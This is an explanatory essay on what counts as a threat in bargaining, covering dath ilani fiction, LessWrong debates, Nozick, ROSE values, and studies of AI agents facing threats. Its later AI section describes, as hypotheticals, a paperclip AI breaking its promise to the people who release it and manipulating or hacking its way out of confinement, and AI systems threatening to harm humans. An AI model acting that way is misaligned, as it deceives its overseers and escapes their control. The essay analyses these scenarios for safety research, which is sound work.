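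But the bandits also had to ride there. If the ride lowers their payoff by 2, raiding farmers who refuse leaves them with 1 − 2 = −1, and they would do better to stay home. A known policy of refusing would therefore protect the farmers after all. If the ride lowers their payoff by only 0.5, the bandits come out 0.5 ahead even when the farmers refuse, so they will come anyway. Whether refusal can deter someone depends on what he gains from the whole venture, including any losses he takes before he makes his demand. Counting only from the demand onward can give the wrong answer.

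### Harm that is only worth doing if it works

Much of the argument about blackmail depends on the purpose of the harm. On this view, a threat is a declared intention to harm someone unless they comply, when the harm is worthwhile only if it changes what they do. Dath ilani law follows the same idea when it permits exile for killers but not crucifixion for tax evaders.

Judging by purpose and judging by cost usually give the same answer, but hunting the shirt thief counts as a threat by cost and not by purpose. The victim loses more by hunting the thief than he gets back, but the hunt is useful to the group because it stops this thief from robbing others.

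A blackmailer who ruins a victim after a refusal can't change that victim's decision, but he may do it to frighten the next victim. He would have an excuse if the definition of a threat counted only the effect on the present target, so it has to include the effect on everyone who might learn from the example.

A larger problem is that refusing an unfair offer is a threat on either definition. In July 2026 a LessWrong user made this point about the $10 ultimatum game. Suppose you plan to keep $9 and offer $1. You want more money and have no wish to hurt anyone. The other player says that if you offer less than $5, neither of you will get anything. Rejecting $1 costs her $1, and she made the commitment only because she thinks it will work on you. The user compared her to a partner who says "do these dishes right now or I'll break up with you". LessWrong's usual advice is to reject unfair offers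 and never give in to threats, and the user couldn't see how both could be right.

The jellychip rule has this problem even though it uses dice. A child who rejects a 7:5 split 15% of the time still hurts both players each time he rejects it, and he does so only because of the effect on proposers. One reply was that accepting some of the time at least avoids pointless spite. That is a good reason to prefer the rule to always refusing, but it doesn't show that the rule isn't a threat.

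Some people in the debate accepted the conclusion. One argued that if a proposer would offer $8 when threatened and $2 otherwise, the responder should make the threat. He added that a threatened player should sometimes give in, much as Samin recommends. He treated "threat" as a neutral word for a kind of move, and considered a rule against ever making or rewarding one bad strategy. Others thought that if every possible refusal counts as a threat, the word becomes useless, because the only choices left are to threaten or to accept any offer.

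### Doing the worst you can

Refusing $1 and torturing someone's family both hurt the target, but only the torturer looks for what the target would hate most. This suggests limiting the term "threat" to deliberate attempts to make another agent as badly off as possible by its own standards.

Keltham uses this idea when he speculates about superintelligent beings in other universes. He calls an agent that does this a "pessimizer". His examples are Asmodeus, who finds out what mortals like least and does it to them, and Zon-Kuthon, a god of torture who was once a god of beauty and now hates everything he used to love.

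Keltham imagines a coalition whose members agree to stop pessimizers wherever they find them, even when the victims want something the members don't care about. Agents with more to lose than to gain have the strongest reason to join. Suppose the worst use of some resource is 100 times as bad for you as the best use is good. Suppose also that you think there is only a 10% chance that your partners exist to return the favor, and you expect them to undervalue it by a factor of ten. For each unit you spend protecting others, you then expect a hundredth of a unit of protection in return. You still break even, because you value protection 100 times as highly as the best use of the resource.

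The coalition might explain why somebody powerful would object to Hell, but it defines threats narrowly. By that definition, refusing an unfair offer no longer counts as a threat, which is an improvement, and neither does evicting a tenant or jailing a tax evader. The guarantee of West Berlin probably still counts, because Eisenhower relied on retaliation terrible enough to outweigh the gain from taking the city. The bandits' case depends on whether they kill out of malice or to get rid of witnesses.

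But ordinary blackmailers mostly don't want to do their worst. Someone who threatens to break an arm could have threatened to kill. If only the worst possible harm counted as a threat, a blackmailer could avoid the definition by threatening something slightly less cruel, and the victim would still have the same reasons to refuse.

### Asking for more than a fair share

Many readers think that dath ilani must define "threat" in terms of fairness. On this reading, a responder who insists on $9 of the $10 is making a threat, while one who insists on $5 is only asking for an equal share.

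One reader found support for this in the maxim that nobody should design a society that would stop working if people became more rational. He took the maxim to mean that a threat is an attempt to get more than well-coordinated rational players would give you, by making sure the others get less. The responder who holds out for $5 is not making a threat under this definition, since two such players would get $5 each on average anyway. He thought a flat cut-off at half was a borderline case, because a slight change to the game could turn it into a threat.

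This definition gives the answers most people want. The bandits are making a threat whether or not they would enjoy the killing, because their fair share of the grain is nothing. Eviction for unpaid rent isn't a threat if the rent was fair. A tax evader uses roads and courts that others have paid for, so making him pay his share isn't a threat either. The definition also explains how Keltham can turn down a small share from Pharasma and still believe he isn't extorting her.

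The definition depends entirely on what is fair, so it helps little when people disagree about that, as they did over West Berlin. Eisenhower was defending a fair arrangement if the Western powers had a right to be there, and demanding too much if they didn't.

The numbers in a game can't settle the matter either. In the July 2026 debate, one commenter imagined Alice and Bob dividing some apples. Alice suggests an equal split. Bob replies that each apple is worth 2 on his scale and only 1 on hers, but that is no reason to give him more, because his choice of scale is arbitrary. He might say instead that he is hungrier, and Alice might answer that he is also heavier. Those could be good reasons, but they come from outside the game. Another commenter thought a player might be justified in asking for $8 if he were so deeply in debt that nothing less could save him.

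One commenter suggested letting the wider culture decide what counts as a threat. "I'll call the police if you break into my house" isn't a threat, because people normally call the police about burglars, while "I'll hit you unless you give me money" is. But in Cheliax the wider culture approves of torture as routine discipline. The commenter saw that culture wasn't enough and proposed counting consequences as legitimate if they make a society better to live in. That is reasonable, but it requires people to have a theory of the good society before they can decide whether to pay a blackmailer.

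### What would have happened otherwise

*Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, an older LessWrong post, starts from the observation that a blackmail victim, unlike a shop's customer, would usually have been better off if the other party had never turned up. A blackmailer leaves you with two options that are both worse for you than the default, where he does nothing, whereas an ordinary trade is better for you than the default.

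The post then questions why its definition should depend on the default, which is no longer possible once the blackmailer has sent his letter. But without the default, a man who doesn't blow up your car seems to have given you a present. The post suggests that "blackmail" may just name the feeling you have when your mind has decided, by some process you can't inspect, that you shouldn't cooperate. The rule "Don't respond to blackmail" would then leave nearly everything difficult to intuition.

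People choose different defaults without noticing. If I find a child drowning in a pond and offer to pull him out for $1,000, you are no worse off than if I had stayed at home. It still feels like extortion, because anyone standing by the pond ought to save the child. When firefighters go on strike, the city and the union each accuse the other of endangering the public, since the city's default is a working fire service and the union's is a fair wage. In the nineteenth century, railway companies reportedly made third-class benches uncomfortable to push passengers into second class. Passengers resented this, even though they could have chosen not to travel.

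In the ultimatum game, if the default is that neither player gets any money, the other player's refusal only restores that default. If the default is that your planned offer of $1 goes through, the same refusal leaves you worse off than the default. You can't tell from the game's mathematics which default is correct.

The philosopher Robert Nozick addressed the same problem in his essay *Coercion* (1969). On his account, a threat makes the consequences of your act worse than they would have been in the "normal and expected" course of events, and an offer makes them better. "Expected" can mean either what people predict or what morality requires. Nozick's test case is an owner who beats his slave every day and now proposes to skip a beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to treat the slave.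 When the predicted and the morally required courses of events differ, Nozick generally uses the one the recipient would prefer, so he counts the owner's proposal as a threat.

Nozick's account deals well with the drowning child and with the bandits, since farmers are entitled to expect that nobody will kill them. A tenant who signed a lease knows he can lose the flat if he stops paying, so evicting him is part of the normal course of events. Whether a tax demand counts as a threat depends on whether the state has a right to the money, and the West Berlin case depends on what a country may do to defend an ally. Keltham's case is harder still, because Pharasma can say that nobody normally destroys Creation, while Keltham can say that nobody should be in Hell.

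The table shows how each definition treats the five cases.

| What makes it a threat | Rejecting $1 of $10 | Bandits who prefer killing | Evicting a tenant who won't pay | Jailing a tax evader | West Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm also costs the threatener | Threat | Not a threat | Usually not | Threat | Threat |
| The harm is only worth doing if it changes behavior | Threat | Not a threat, unless the raid depends on payment | Usually not | Threat | Threat |
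| It aims to make the target as badly off as possible | Not a threat | Depends on their motive | Not a threat | Not a threat | Probably |
| It demands more than a fair share | Not a threat | Threat | Not if the rent is fair | Not if the tax is fair | Depends who has a right to the city |
| It leaves the target worse off than the default | Depends on the default | Threat | Depends on the default | Threat | Threat |
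| It is worse than the normal and expected course (Nozick) | Not a threat | Threat | Not a threat | Depends on the right to tax | Disputed |

Definitions based only on what each side wants, whether they look at an action's downside or its purpose, count rejecting a dollar as a threat but don't count what the bandits do as one, at least once they have arrived. Getting the answers most people want requires a judgment about what the parties owe one another.

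### Disguises

Anyone who knows that his targets refuse threats has a reason to make his own threats look like something else.

If a demand counts as a threat only when carrying it out would cost the person making it, he can get around the test by learning to enjoy the harm. A man who likes blowing up cars can ask you for $10,000 to leave yours alone and truthfully say that he is giving up something he would enjoy. A commenter on the blackmail post pointed out that this rewards agents for making themselves sadistic, "so that their threats can look like offers". A blackmailer can also get around the test with Schelling's kind of contract, which makes him pay a penalty for backing down, so that he prefers to carry out the threat.

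A threatener can also find a way to profit from carrying out the threat. Suppose a photographer has a picture whose publication would cost a politician $10,000 in income. If a newspaper will pay him $500 for it, he can ask her for $600 and say he is only inviting her to outbid the paper. But if he spent $2,000 following her, the newspaper's money would not have covered his costs. He took the picture because he expected her to pay, just as the bandits' ride was worth making only if they got grain.

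If the definition of a threat depends on a default, the person making the threat can change the default first. A slave owner who beats his slave every day has made beatings normal, and can then offer relief from them in exchange for something he wants. A definition based on fairness lets him adopt an idea of fairness that suits him. The jellychip rule limits what he gains by claiming too much, but only if his target starts from a sensible idea of what is fair.

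The same commenter would ask the sadist why he became one. If he changed himself because he expected people to pay him to stop, his preference counts as part of the threat. For the same reason, Keltham won't tamper with his grief, and Carissa wants to know who dropped him in Cheliax. Keltham thinks powerful beings elsewhere follow the same rule. He imagines one that pays to improve certain events if others would have caused them anyway, but not if somebody staged them to get its money.

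Asking where a preference came from is a better test than looking only at the preference. It correctly identifies the photographer and the bandits as making threats, and it fits the reason for refusing threats, which is to make them unprofitable before anyone invests in them. Another commenter on the blackmail post drew a similar line, arguing that if you pay blackmailers, people will spend their time digging up your secrets, whereas paying traders leads people to spend it getting things you want.

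But dath ilani schooling fails the test. Adults teach children to reject unfair offers because proposers respond to that policy. If proposers never did, the children would only lose jellychips by following it. Human anger may have evolved for much the same reason, without anybody choosing it. If we judge preferences by their origins, we therefore have to condemn the jellychip rule along with the sadist, unless we add that the children are only asking for what is fair.

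The test also requires far more knowledge than most people have. Golarion's gods can examine one another's preferences, but ordinary people have to rely on what others say. Early in their time at his fortress, Keltham asked Carissa to promise not to use her greater intelligence against him, and said that he might otherwise have to turn her into a statue until he had caught up. He meant this as an honest account of his best alternative, but she heard a threat to end her life. To people in Golarion, a best alternative sounds like "a threat framed bizarrely". Carissa later explains that they don't believe the powerful when they describe what they would do anyway, because the powerful exaggerate it to get concessions.

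### The explanation that never came

The authors promised a fuller account of the rule but don't appear to have written it. When LessWrong users argued about the ultimatum game in July 2026, they offered their own definitions instead of citing one from dath ilan. One user doubted that anyone had found a solid formal answer, and thought that an answer would need a way to single out a privileged "null" action, which is the old problem of the default.

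At the end of their long exchange of thoughts, Keltham is about to show Carissa the Algorithm that would let each rely on the other's promises, but the next post is an animated picture. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's 2024 admission that the field doesn't yet have the mathematics to prove what he believes about bargaining, since authors can write about a civilization that has a theorem they lack.

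## Bargaining and threats among AI systems

Yudkowsky expects highly intelligent agents to refuse threats and therefore to receive few. Nobody has proved this, and most doubts about it concern AI systems, which may one day bargain over much higher stakes than the shoes and jellychips in Project Lawful's examples.

### What software can do that people can't

People can seldom prove that they would refuse a threat, but an AI system might do so by letting the other side read its code or run a copy of it. Few human blackmailers can predict people with the 91% accuracy that refusal required in the earlier example, but a blackmailer who can run the target's program on the exact threat he is considering might reach it.

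Copies could also make a reputation more valuable. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI agent, all with the same policy. If one copy refuses a blackmailer, the company may lose 10, but the blackmailer also learns what the other 999 copies would do. A single person might wait years before one refusal prevented the ten payments of 1 that would offset the same loss.

The same abilities also help the threatener. With a copy of the target, he can try thousands of threats in private until one works. He can show his own code to prove that he will punish every refusal, so he doesn't need one of Schelling's contracts. Two agents who can read each other's code still have to settle which of them adapts to the other.

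Some researchers worry that early AI systems will bargain badly by default, because a developer can make a system very capable without making it good at reaching agreements. They mention wars between great powers as a possible result.

### How bad a carried-out threat could be

Samin would give in to threats just rarely enough to make them unprofitable, and thinks smart agents probably won't threaten each other. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that looks for ways to reduce suffering, worries about what happens if smart agents do threaten each other.

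In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, a post on the group's blog, Baumann treats carried-out threats as an important source of "s-risks", or risks of suffering on an enormous scale. Someone who wants to sway an AI system will look for the outcome that ranks worst under its goals. If the system has learned to care about what people want, the most effective threat may be to kill people. A dispute between two AI systems over money or computing power could therefore do most of its harm to humans who had no part in it.

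This is consistent with Samin's view that such conflicts will be rare. Suppose a system loses 1 by giving in and 1,000 when a threat against it is carried out, and two systems misjudge each other once in a hundred encounters. The system then loses an average of 10 per encounter to these misjudgments, ten times what it would lose by always giving in.

A commenter who recommended the group's work to Samin's readers thought that Yudkowsky must either see strong reasons why targets have the advantage over threateners, or trust superintelligent agents to work it out. The commenter didn't think either was a good enough reason to stop working on ways to prevent threats by or against the AI systems that people deploy. One practical reason to start early is Baumann's point that developers could build some protections into an AI system from the beginning, which may be easier than persuading other agents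 later that its goals have changed.

### Why cooperative agents may owe people nothing

Even if AI systems kept the peace among themselves, people might not benefit. Soares argued this in an essay to which Yudkowsky contributed a few paragraphs. He was answering people who hoped that an AI with alien goals would have game-theoretic reasons to leave humanity a few stars. His example is an AI that wants only paperclips.

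Soares starts with a variation on Newcomb's problem. A being called Omicron puts $1 million in one box and $1,000 in another, and lets an agent take either or both. Omicron hasn't predicted anything, so an agent using logical decision theory (LDT) takes both. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would leave the $1,000, but only because the predictor's choice depends on the agent's. Similarly, it cooperates with another agent in the prisoner's dilemma when that gets it more of what it wants, not out of a general fondness for agents who reason as it does.

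Suppose people have locked up the paperclip AI, and it promises them half the universe if they let it out. They don't fully understand how it thinks. They guess there is a 50% chance it will keep its word, decide that a quarter of the universe on average is better than they can expect otherwise, and release it.

But these people would have released the AI whether or not it was going to keep its word. It gets half the universe if it keeps the promise and all of it if it doesn't, so it breaks the promise. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver can tell whether the traveller will pay, which gives the traveller a reason to be someone who pays. The people releasing the AI can't tell whether it will keep its word, so it has no such reason to keep it.

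People might try to learn how to tell whether an AI would betray them. Soares thinks they would have to understand the AI's mind so thoroughly that no traitor could fool them, and that anyone who understood minds that well could build an AI that wanted good things for people in the first place. He also expects a real paperclip AI to manipulate or hack its way out long before anyone finished studying it.

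Another idea is to threaten the AI. People could declare that if they survive in some possible futures, they will run huge numbers of copies of the AI and make each one miserable if the original betrayed them. Soares answers that this is a threat in the technical sense, because people would make it only in the hope that it works. LDT agents don't give in to threats, so in this case dath ilan's rule protects the AI from humans. If the AI ignores the threat, carrying it out just wastes resources.

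Refusing threats doesn't protect us from the AI in return. It deters someone whose only reason to harm us is to change what we do. An AI that wants our planet's matter for paperclips gains by taking it however we respond, so it has no need to threaten us, and our refusal wouldn't deter it.

Soares allows some exceptions. An LDT agent would treat a helpless party well if most of the wealth in its universe belonged to agents who punish anyone that doesn't. He guesses the universe isn't like that, but this is hard to check. He also thinks an AI might save scans of human brains in case friendly aliens wanted to buy them, but then the survivors would owe their lives to the aliens' compassion.

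The argument is also about an AI that doesn't care about people. If training happened to give an AI some real concern for humans, it would have a reason to help them whatever decision theory it used. Soares considers such concern a false hope and argues this separately. He seems right on the narrower point that being good at cooperation gives an agent no reason to share with those who have nothing to offer and can't tell whether it will keep a bargain.

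### Dividing gains so that threats don't pay

Some people have tried to design bargaining rules under which a threatener gains nothing by being able to do more damage. They start from a rule under which that ability does help the threatener. It comes from *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), in which Nash extended his theory of bargaining to situations where threats matter. In his threat game, as *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes it, each player chooses what to do if talks fail, and the two then receive the Nash bargaining solution with those choices as the fallback.

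When the players can pay each other, this means dividing the gain over the fallback equally. The earlier blackmailer can inflict a harm of 10 while losing 2 himself. If the target can do nothing except pay, and the blackmailer names the harm as his fallback, the target starts from −10 and the blackmailer from −2. Avoiding the harm saves them 12 in total, or 6 each, so the target pays 4 and ends up at −4, while the blackmailer ends up at +4. If the blackmailer finds a way to inflict 20 while still losing only 2, the target pays 9.

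Nash's players therefore gain from devising more harmful threats, even if they never carry them out. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* notes that a player can do worse under this solution than in an ordinary equilibrium without bargaining. The target here is an example, since a blackmailer who couldn't commit to carrying out his threat would prefer to do nothing.

A LessWrong user called Diffractor proposed the ROSE value as a replacement. The name stands for "random-order surplus extraction". For two players who can pay each other, it works like this:

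1. One player moves first and assumes that the other will then do whatever is best for himself, unless somebody pays him to do otherwise.
2. The first player picks the action that leaves her best off after paying him just enough to do what is best for the two of them together.
3. The second player agrees to give her that much, provided that she helps to reach the best total, and keeps whatever is left.
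4. The players work out the same thing with the order reversed, and each receives the average of the two results.

If the blackmailer acted only for his own sake, he would do nothing, which is worth 0 to him, so the target owes him 0 whether the threatened harm is 20 or 2,000. But somebody with a real interest at stake still gets compensation. Suppose a neighbor would gain 3 by felling a tree, and you would lose 10. Under ROSE, you pay him 3 to leave it standing, while splitting the gains over the fallback evenly would have you pay 6.5. The ROSE result fits the idea of a best alternative in *Project Lawful*.

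| What the other player can do | You pay in Nash's threat game | You pay under ROSE |
|---|---|---|
| Inflict a harm of 10 at a cost of 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Inflict a harm of 20 at a cost of 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Fell a tree, gaining 3 and costing you 10 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Start a machine that inflicts the harm of 10 unless you hand over 9 | 4 | 4.5 |

The last row shows the main weakness, as Diffractor admits. The proof that ROSE resists threats covers harm that the threatener can add to any outcome, but not harm that happens only if you refuse, which is how most blackmail works. Your best reply is to hand over 9 if the blackmailer moves first and starts the machine, but you owe nothing if you move first, so the average is 4.5. Making the harm worse doesn't raise this figure, but demanding more does, as long as you would still rather meet the demand than suffer the harm.

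One reader wasn't sure that a rule should resist every move of this kind. A householder who defends his gold also makes stealing worse for the thief, and nobody wants the thief to ignore the defense.

Another reader described a baker who has already baked a loaf and can only give it to Alice or throw it away. Neither option is worth anything to him, so Alice owes him about a cent. To get more, he would have to phone her before baking and agree on a price that at least covers the ingredients. The fair payment depends a great deal on which moves the game allows. If both sides can hold out over the price of a widget worth $5 to one person and $13 to the other, ROSE gives the halfway price of $9.

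When the players can't pay each other, a game can have several ROSE solutions, and the players have to bargain over which to use. A commenter added that ROSE describes a norm people might adopt for dividing gains, and isn't really decision theory. A blackmailer who would get 4 under Nash's rule and 0 under ROSE has no obvious reason to adopt ROSE.

Diffractor ends a list of open questions by asking what this implies for the ending of *planecrash*. If Keltham is treated as the only one who can act, and Pharasma as able only to compensate him, she should give him just enough to make Creation slightly better than its destruction, which would have pleased Carissa. If the two have to agree on a new arrangement, as with the widget, he can expect closer to an even share.

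### Giving a threat a harmless target

Refusal leaves some risk that a threatener will misjudge the target and carry out the threat. Baumann proposes making that outcome less terrible by giving the agent a surrogate goal, an idea he credits originally to the researcher Caspar Oesterheld. A surrogate goal is something pointless that the agent cares about as much as the things that really matter. Baumann's example is preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. A blackmailer could then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill someone.

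Suppose an AI agent bargains for its owner and gives in to 70% of threats. With the earlier figures, the owner loses 1 when the agent gives in and 10 when it refuses, an average loss of 3.7. Now suppose the agent minds the blackmailer burning 2 of his own money as much as it minds the owner losing 10. If he threatens to do that instead, the owner loses 1 when the agent gives in and nothing when it refuses, an average loss of 0.7. With either threat, the blackmailer collects 1 in 70% of cases and spends 2 in the rest, so he gains 0.1 on average and has no reason to object to the change.

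People can't easily give themselves such goals, although Baumann wonders whether anger at the burning of flags or holy books works a little like one.

The owner still pays the blackmailer as often as before, and a malicious agent could use the payments to become powerful. A dath ilani would probably dislike this. But Baumann thinks a surrogate goal is compatible with other defenses, and suggests adding it before adopting a policy of refusing threats. If a threatener then decides to punish the owner for refusing, he will at least target the sphere.

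The threatener also has to believe that the agent has the surrogate goal. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that people mostly judge what an agent wants by watching what it does. An agent that spends money preventing platinum spheres wastes its owner's resources, but if it ignores the spheres, it looks as if it doesn't care about them. Baumann hopes developers can avoid this problem by making an AI system's goals visible to everyone.

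Private information also causes trouble. Suppose the agent thinks that an attack on its owner would cost a rival $100, and so minds the rival burning $100 as much as the attack. If the attack would really cost the rival only $80, he will threaten the attack instead. The agent could mind the burning of a smaller sum, say $70, but then every rival can threaten the agent more cheaply.

Yudkowsky objects that the arrangement isn't stable. Once an agent truly cares about platinum spheres, it has a reason to protect them with a second surrogate goal, or to stop caring about them so that nobody can use them against it. Baumann replies that the agent could also care about keeping its goals as they are. He adds that an agent following updateless decision theory wouldn't have to change its goals at all. It could take threats about spheres seriously because that was the best policy.

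### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of what Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer call a *safe* Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and at least one person better off. A change to a game is a safe Pareto improvement if it does this no matter how the players would have played the original game, so nobody has to predict who would have won.

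That requirement rules out some options that look attractive. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) describes a choice between letting Alice and Bob play Chicken and giving them $5 each. The $5 would leave Alice worse off if she would have won more than that in Chicken, so you can't tell which to choose without knowing how they would have played.

Suppose two owners have AI drivers that play Chicken with the earlier payoffs, where each side loses 100 in a crash. The owners fit brakes that stop the cars just before a collision, so that each side loses only 2, and have both drivers treat an emergency stop exactly as they would a crash. Each driver then swerves or holds course as it would have without the brakes. If the drivers would have crashed one time in twenty, each owner saves an average of 4.9 per game, and if they would never have crashed, neither owner is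 worse off.

All of this assumes that the drivers behave as before. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states the assumption formally: if two games have the same structure, and neither contains an option that is always worse than another, the players reach matching outcomes in both.

An owner has a strong motive to break this assumption. Once a crash loses him only 2 instead of 100, he would want his driver to hold course unless the other driver was more than 83% likely to do the same, up from 4.8% before. An owner who secretly changes his driver's instructions wins nearly every time if the other doesn't, but if both do, they both lose from frequent emergency stops. Each owner therefore has to be able to inspect the other's driver. DiGiovanni's Clippy turned down a compromise for a similar reason.

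*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a method it calls renegotiation for agents that act through programs. Each agent adds a step to the program it would have used anyway. If the original programs would have clashed, the new ones switch to an outcome better for both agents. The switch happens only if both programs include the extra step, and the agents still have to find an outcome that each accepts as an improvement.

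### Language models in the ultimatum game

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested how six language models divide sums of money from $10 to $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was either a human or another AI. The researchers repeated each combination 50 times, starting afresh each time. The models named the amount they would offer as proposers and the smallest share they would accept as responders.

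| Model | Average share offered | Average smallest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Human proposers give away a little over 40% on average, and their most common offer is half. GPT-5 mini came closest to backward induction, both as proposer and as responder. Its average offer is below the average minimum that every other model in the table would accept, so if those figures held in a real match, they would all reject its offer. Mistral and the smaller Llama model gave away well over half.

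The answers also depended heavily on the wording. The paper estimates that in a $10 game against another AI, Llama 3.3 offered about 92% when playing for itself and about 20% when advising a person. Four of the six models offered smaller shares as the stakes rose.

Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training with human feedback made some models too polite to bargain well. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. In one answer, Mistral advised a person to keep $1 and offer an AI $9 to make acceptance more likely. Other explanations contained mistakes, such as calling the game zero-sum, and the researchers warn against assuming that the models' stated reasons produced their offers.

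GPT-5 mini's willingness to accept almost anything doesn't show that it gives in to threats. The proposer never saw the responder's policy, so a model couldn't have earned a better offer by refusing low ones. A model also couldn't express the jellychip rule in its answer, because a responder following that rule has no single smallest share to report.

### Language models facing threats

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) presented language models with threats. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumors about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In a second version, the company says it will burn an equal amount of its own money. A third version contains a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

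The researchers wanted models to give in to money-burning exactly as often as they gave in to ordinary threats. They tried four methods:

- A single prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on examples of the right response.
- A three-step procedure had the model detect a money-burning threat, translate it into the ordinary threat, and then respond to the translation in a fresh context with no mention of surrogate goals.
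- A variant of the three-step procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the translating.

Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure matched the original behavior about equally well, and both did much better than the single prompt. The team also used 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, to check that the models' responses to burning money hadn't changed in general. The three-step procedure changed their answers by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, while fine-tuning changed them by about 9. GPT-3.5 translated poorly and produced usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

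In early trials before the main experiment, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones, perhaps because people in ordinary writing rarely threaten something the other person doesn't mind. Either habit would have spoiled the test, so the team rewrote the prompts to produce a mixture of responses and to discourage giving in to pointless threats. The final rates therefore don't measure how often the models would give in by default.

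The early refusals didn't necessarily follow dath ilani reasoning either. A model may refuse because it has worked out that refusing deters threats, or because it was trained not to cooperate with criminals. These two reasons would lead to different choices if a demand were harmless and refusing couldn't deter anyone, but the researchers weren't trying to distinguish between them.

The models were also several generations behind the systems of late 2026. Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and also tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. A newer model might reason far better about what a threatener expects. But training a model on 69 scenarios changed how it responded to threats, and the change held up on the other 32. That result may carry over to later systems. If it does, their response to threats may depend more on what their developers choose to teach them than on what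 a perfectly rational agent would do.

Neither experiment included a threatener who could study the target before deciding whether to threaten it, so neither could show whether refusing leads to fewer threats. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents extract from a model. If those agents could also inspect many models and choose which to threaten, the test could show whether models that refuse are threatened less often.
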